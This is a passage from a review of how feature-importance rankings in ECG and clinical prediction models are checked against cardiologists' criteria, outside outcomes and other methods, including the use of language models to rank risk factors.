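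Some of the labels came from the recording device. According to Wagner and colleagues, cardiologists wrote the first report for 67% of the recordings and the device wrote it for 31%. A person is recorded as having confirmed the device's report for 4% of all recordings, and for the other 27% the information about confirmation is incomplete. Where nobody corrected the device, a method that agrees with the cardiologists' criteria has recovered part of the device's program. The labels may also explain the T wave's ranking, if the cardiologists or the device took the T wave into account. Comparing the rankings from human labels with those from device labels would be an easy check, and ECG readers could also label a sample of recordings with the T wave hidden.

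Agreement between importance rankings and cardiologists' criteria is more informative when the outcome comes from outside the ECG. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes a random forest that uses 73 ECG measurements to detect heart attacks with a blocked artery. Among 3,287 ambulance patients, its AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for practising physicians. Two of the three measurements with the highest Shapley scores came from lead aVL, where doctors have long looked for early signs of certain blockages. The review concludes that the ranking validates the doctors' principle. Because a blocked artery is not defined by an ECG rule, the ranking does support the principle as a predictor, but not as an explanation of the artery's condition.

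One outside standard for left bundle branch block is whether treatment works. In 2011 Strauss introduced a stricter definition, based on the ECGs of patients who benefited from a pacemaker that makes the lower chambers beat together. In *Revisiting Abnormalities of Ventricular Depolarization* (2025), Gurnani, Patlatzoglou and colleagues set aside the existing labels, used an algorithm to sort recordings with wide QRS complexes into new groups, and examined what happened to the patients in each. Heart scans can also serve as a standard. For *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), researchers pretrained an ECG model on paired scans, and six cardiologists diagnosed heart-muscle disease better with its help. A ranking of ECG measurements scored against any of these standards could be right even where it disagrees with the textbook.

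### Other comparisons with experts

Importance methods often disagree with one another, even before their rankings are compared with experts' criteria. Researchers who predicted several patient outcomes from health records scored the variables by one-at-a-time statistical tests, information measures, permutation importance and regression weights, and found that the scores generally correlated poorly. This is not necessarily a fault, since a regression weight depends on the other variables and a one-at-a-time test ignores them. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening* (2026) combines a one-at-a-time measure, a tree-split score and permutation importance into one ranking, weighted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The combined score may pick useful variables, but it doesn't measure any single property of a variable.

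Another group of researchers compared expert and algorithmic rankings by predictive performance rather than agreement. For each of five clinical datasets, on bacterial survival, birthweight, breast cancer, diabetes and heart attacks, they asked 15 experts to rate the variables on a five-point scale. Four algorithms ranked the same variables, and models built from the experts' and the algorithms' rankings performed about equally well. This design does not assume that the experts are right, but models built from two lists can predict equally well even when the lists share few variables, because related variables can replace one another.

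*A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making* (Dingle, 2023) ranked variables for predicting intensive care outcomes and showed the results to a panel of clinicians. The more accurate models gave more weight to clinically relevant variables. When Dingle retrained the models on only the highest-ranked variables, the better models came within 0.02 of their full-set AUC using 1% to 5% of the variables, which confirms that the top variables carry most of the information. Neither check would have caught the oxygen ratio, which clinicians and a forest both ranked first, but for different reasons.

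Some recent work uses experts' expectations to evaluate models. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores a model's interpretability partly by whether its most important variables are those that clinicians would expect. This score would penalize a model for using a real but unfamiliar sign and reward it for relying on a familiar variable for the wrong reason. *Bionic Wearable ECG with Multimodal Large Language Models* reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 between the parts of an ECG its model attends to and the changes that cardiologists marked. It takes this as evidence that the patterns are not spurious, but the correlation shows only that the model and the cardiologists focus on the same parts of the ECG.

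A model can also agree with cardiologists because of how it was trained. *ECG-R1* (2026) describes a language model trained on ECG interpretations written under a diagnostic protocol. Four cardiologists rated the model's accuracy at 4.34, against 3.89 for an earlier model trained without the protocol. The result is useful if the aim is a model that reasons as cardiologists do, but it doesn't independently support the protocol.

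*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 methods that highlight parts of an ECG, without using diagnostic criteria. Two measures assessed whether the highlights fell on the abnormal part of the ECG, and a third assessed how much the model's predictions worsened when the highlighted parts were altered. Grad-CAM scored best by a large margin. The third measure depends only on the model, so a method that correctly showed that the model relied on a proxy would score well on it.

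Researchers have begun asking language models which variables matter. *LLM4CKD* (2026) has them rank risk factors for chronic kidney disease, then compares their rankings with known associations and with Shapley importance in a model trained on patient data. The language models were presumably trained on the literature that established those associations, so agreement with it may be mere recall. The comparison with the patient data is more useful, because a language model that wasn't trained on that data can't have learned its gaps and recording habits. Researchers can then investigate the variables on which the two rankings differ, much as Gennatas and colleagues could investigate the variables in their disputed rules.

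A language model's agreement with another importance ranking is not independent evidence if the model saw that ranking first. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) tested a small language model on 300 patients under four conditions. In two of them, the prompt included the five variables with the highest Shapley importance for that patient in a boosted-tree model, with their scores and directions. Any agreement between the two models in those conditions may only reflect what the prompt contained, including any proxy that the tree model had picked up.
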